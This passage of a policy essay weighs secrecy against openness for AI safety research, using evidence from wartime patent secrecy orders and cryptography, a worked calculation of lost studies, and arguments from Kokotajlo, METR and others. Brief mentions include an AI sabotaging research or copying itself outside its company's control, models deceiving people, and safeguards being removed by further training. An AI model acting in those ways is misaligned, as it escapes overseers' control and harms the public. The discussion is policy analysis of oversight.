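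Except for the wartime research contractors, people in the five cases with a comparison group produced less when they lost access to information and more when they gained it. Most of the lost work did not reappear after people regained access.

People who could learn of the work in some other way generally lost less. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe an older example of this pattern in their 2020 draft. From 1734, British patent owners had to file a technical description, which anyone could read in London for a fee. Cox found that invention then increased in London, where the descriptions were easy to consult.

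The percentages in the table measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only the study of patents filed between 1982 and 2000 compares full secrecy with openness, so its estimates are the most useful for AI. The cryptography cases have no comparison group, but only they show how long outsiders took to find a secret for themselves.

### Why the loss could be smaller or larger for AI safety

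Losing patents and sales probably drove some small firms out of their fields after the war. AI safety researchers seldom rely on patents, so classification would rarely deprive them of royalties or exclusive rights, which lowers the expected harm to later research.

It does little to reduce the loss to everyone else. Inventors learn more from articles and conversations than from patents, and classification stops all three. In a survey of research managers by Cohen and colleagues, cited in a draft by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, American firms ranked patents below scientific publications and informal exchanges as sources of information. In another survey, only 5 per cent of about 400 inventors named patents as an important influence on their invention. Most of the harm from secrecy orders therefore probably came from preventing inventors from publishing or discussing their work, and that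 harm would carry over to AI.

Classification also has a stricter legal test than secrecy orders, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2014. If officials follow that test, they should restrict fewer techniques and so do less total harm to later research. But the techniques they do restrict may be unusually important, in which case each restriction would do more harm. After 1914, losing access to the very best foreign work hurt scientists most, whereas the antecedent patents in the later study of secrecy orders were mostly ordinary.

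Security clearances could reduce the loss considerably. In both studies of secrecy orders, contractors lost less than others. The later study's published figures, a fall of 27 per cent for contractors and 72 per cent for others, may exaggerate the difference. In the 2020 draft, a Poisson model, which is also designed for counts, gives falls of 19 and 31 per cent.

AI research might suit such a system because relatively few people work at the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. But many of them are foreign citizens, who would find it hard to get an American clearance. Cleared researchers would also need a reason to see each technique, so a laboratory could have hundreds of cleared employees and still not know what a competitor had found.

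Established companies may not object to this. Gross points out that restrictions on information can benefit incumbents, because their rivals also lose access to new ideas. A large AI company with clearances might therefore support a secrecy rule that harms the field.

Researchers far from the main laboratories would probably lose most. An academic in Nairobi can normally read a preprint on the same day as an engineer in San Francisco, but if the work were secret, only the engineer might hear about it from a colleague. The evidence on distance from secrecy orders is weak because the confidence intervals are wide. The Poisson estimates show a more regular pattern than the main ones, with falls of 9 per cent within 500 km, 23 per cent between 500 and 1,000 km, and 26 per cent beyond that.

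Three years is also a long time in AI. In 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a three-year restriction would last for five to seven doublings. A technique could be useless by the time researchers were free to study it. For example, a method that reads a model's written reasoning has little value if newer models no longer write out their reasoning legibly.

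Even a few months of secrecy could matter in AI research. Short secrecy orders barely delayed publication of inventions, because patents came out slowly anyway. But AI researchers can post a preprint as soon as they finish it, so a six-month restriction would delay publication by the full six months.

The speed of the field could also reduce the loss, because other researchers may soon find the same technique. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required no more computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, can provide. These innovations made models more capable, not safer, but a small group could probably test many safety ideas with as little computing power. Other safety ideas require access to a frontier model, and outsiders might take much longer to rediscover those.

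Neither study of secrecy orders measures the harm done when people cannot use an invention, which may be the largest harm for AI safety. Suppose six developers each have the same number of dangerous failures, and one invents a test that would prevent half of any developer's failures. If all six use the test, total failures fall by half. If only the inventor uses it, they fall by a twelfth. The people harmed by the other five developers' models may never have chosen to use them. Something similar happened with the Japanese cipher FEAL.

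Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If Merkle and Hellman had kept their flawed cipher secret, users might have trusted it for much longer. A flawed safety technique could be worse than none, because a developer might release a dangerous model after a faulty test made it look safe.

The prospect of secrecy could also deter people from working on AI safety, as Adleman's reluctance to take the NSA's money suggests. Nobody knows how many would leave. Scher speculates that an international ban, possibly with prison sentences, would reduce frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Classifying a few safety techniques would surely have a much smaller effect, since researchers could still work on everything else.

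### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the loss rates. Suppose a new safety technique improves on an older, public one. If the new technique were also public, 200 studies would build on the older one over the next three years, and half would come from laboratories that could get clearances.

The loss rates come from citations to antecedent patents, so the calculation counts studies that build on the older technique. Research on the secret technique itself would probably fall more.

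Two of the three loss rates, 29 and 41 per cent, are the lower and higher estimates from the later study. The third is zero, which allows for the possibility that the affected earlier work had worse prospects regardless of secrecy. Cleared laboratories lose nothing as long as they have access to the secret work, as the wartime contractors did.

| Loss among researchers without access | Open publication | Access for cleared laboratories only | Full secrecy |
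|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 studies | 200 | 200 |
| 29% | 200 | 171 | 142 |
| 41% | 200 | 159 | 118 |

With a loss of 29 per cent, for example, outsiders produce 71 studies instead of 100, while the cleared laboratories still produce 100, for a total of 171. Under full secrecy, the cleared laboratories also lose 29 studies, and the total falls to 142.

To see which assumption matters most, take that middle case, in which 29 studies are missing, and change one number at a time:

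| Assumption | Values | Studies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies expected under openness | 40 to 1,000 | 6 to 145 |
| Loss among researchers without access | None to 41% | 0 to 41 |
| Share of studies from cleared laboratories | 80% to 20% | 12 to 46 |
| Loss in cleared laboratories | None to 29% | 29 to 58 |

The answer depends most on the expected number of studies. The range for that number is a guess, but a wide range is realistic because a few inventions attract far more later work than the rest. The matched secret patents in the study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues received between 0 and 179 citations each. Officials would have to decide on secrecy before anybody knew whether a technique would attract much later work.

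The loss among outsiders could also be higher than 41 per cent. If it were 72 per cent, as it was for owners without defence contracts in the later study, the middle case would lose 72 studies even though cleared laboratories did half the research.

Not every missing study is a loss to AI safety as a whole, because some researchers would work on another safety problem instead and might achieve just as much there. But the calculation leaves out the harm done when developers cannot use the technique and when mistakes go unnoticed.

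### When secrecy is worth its cost

Secrecy over a technique is worthwhile if

*d* × *h* > *R* + *A* + *E*

Here *d* is the number of months by which secrecy delays a rival or attacker, and *h* is the average harm that each month of delay prevents. *R* is the value of the lost research, *A* is the harm from developers who go without the technique, and *E* is the harm from mistakes that researchers find late or never.

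The delay *d* can be much shorter than the period of secrecy. If a rival steals the technique or discovers it independently after eight months, most of the benefit ends then, but the harms continue until the government releases it. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for some twenty years after outsiders had published the same ideas. During those years the secrecy no longer kept the ideas from anyone, though GCHQ may have had other reasons for it, such as hiding what it knew.

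A good secrecy rule would therefore end the restriction as soon as rivals had the technique. According to Gross, wartime agencies could lift an order if the enemy had comparable technology or the invention had lost its strategic value. They seldom did so before 1945, and OSRD's files record the early release of only 311 of 4,837 secret applications. The agencies also had to judge what the enemy knew, which is difficult even with good intelligence.

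For some safety techniques, *h* may be close to zero or negative. A better torpedo in enemy hands is bad for the United States, but a Chinese company that learns how to stop its AI from deceiving people makes everybody safer. Publication does more harm if the technique also makes models more capable or shows attackers how to get around a safeguard.

How much of a technique is secret also matters. In tests for nuclear risks, officials can restrict just the questions and answers. Few researchers need the answers, but a weapon-builder might find them very useful. By contrast, many developers could use a general method for detecting deception, and an attacker would gain little from it. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify for the nuclear answers than for the detection method.

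### The case for secrecy

People have argued for years about publishing AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, cites a 2020 paper by Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publication reduces misuse.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued early on that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought it would make sense to share less of the science as AI came closer.

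This is a better argument for withholding research on capabilities than for withholding research on safety. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing techniques that make safe AI easier to build reduces the problem. But the two kinds of research overlap. A method that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model safer and also more useful, including to someone with bad intentions.

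Another concern is that the alignment community is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit", as the full title of *Position* (2026) puts it. The methods that stop a model from helping criminals could also let a government stop it from discussing politics. The paper still opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned models have already been linked to suicides and the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision.

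Secrecy would be an odd remedy for censorship in any case, because it would leave the newest methods with governments, the most likely censors, and withhold them from the outside researchers who might detect their use.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further than most proposals by suggesting the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Agencies could then classify sensitive AI research, even if it took place outside government, to keep dangerous knowledge from rogue actors.

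The nuclear comparison is weaker for AI safety. According to the same paper, scientists had published the physics behind the atomic bomb over the preceding decades, and building a bomb required a huge infrastructure. Having to build that infrastructure slowed other countries even when they knew the principles. Many AI techniques need only a written description, some code and a few chips, so a leak would do more to defeat a secrecy policy.

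Leicht expects the government to tighten its control over AI whether or not this is wise. He thinks it could succeed where it failed with encryption, because AI depends on expensive data centres and on companies that need the government's goodwill. He also points out that anyone with an open model can remove its safeguards by training it further. These are reasons to control chips and models, but a paper on a safety technique is much more like a paper on a cipher, and just as hard to recall once someone has posted it.

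An international halt on the most advanced AI would provide a stronger reason for restrictions. Scher argues that limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers make progress with the chips they already had. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including reviewing some research before publication. He leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, but a safety technique that greatly improved capabilities would be an obvious candidate. Without such a treaty, withholding the technique would slow safety work while rivals continued to improve their models by other means.

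### The case for openness

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argues in detail for openness. He is mainly concerned with companies secretly building AI as capable as the best human experts. He expects that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He also expects the government to hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak.

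Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their arguments for why their systems are safe and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would stay secret.

If his estimate of the brainpower is right, clearing a few laboratories would achieve little. Their share of the research in the calculation above would be at most a tenth instead of half, and the middle case would lose at least 52 studies instead of 29. But his estimate is a guess, and ten thousand newcomers would not be as productive as the specialists who built the system.

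Kokotajlo no longer accepts the usual objection that openness helps rivals. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and that China will learn the important facts through spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that an argument for why a system is safe does not help anyone build a faster one.

This reply works better for China than for a small criminal group or a competing American company, neither of which can spy nearly as well. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh that harm. His argument is also about what the public should know about powerful systems, so someone could accept all of it and still want to withhold a particular technique that helped attackers.

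METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI used only inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Secret development would expose the public to these risks without its knowledge or consent. Government inspectors could address some of this without publishing anything, but the public would have to trust them. METR also wants strict security for dangerous models, so it treats openness about risks as compatible with secrecy over details.

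Fist and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides. They recommend that companies publish more about how AI progress works and how they manage risks, partly to help outside scientists do better work on alignment and security. They would make disclosure compulsory only for topics such as risk management and safety incidents. Some sensitive information would go only to the government, and companies might withhold breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

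That exception makes sense, because secrecy cannot delay a rival that already has the technique. But it is hard to apply. The company or agency that wants secrecy would usually judge what foreigners know, and outsiders could not check its claim, just as they could not check Inman's claims about cryptography in 1980.

A review committee could make decisions to withhold results easier to challenge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes one for each such decision, made up of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. A company could replace the external expert with its own safety team to protect proprietary knowledge, but the more serious claims would still require a named outside reviewer. A permanent body that keeps minutes would review the most serious claims.

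This would be a clear improvement on the wartime system. But a committee that keeps excellent records can still overlook the harm to researchers who never learn of the technique, as the wartime reviewers seem to have done. To avoid this, the committee would need to estimate who else would use the technique and set a date to reconsider its decision.
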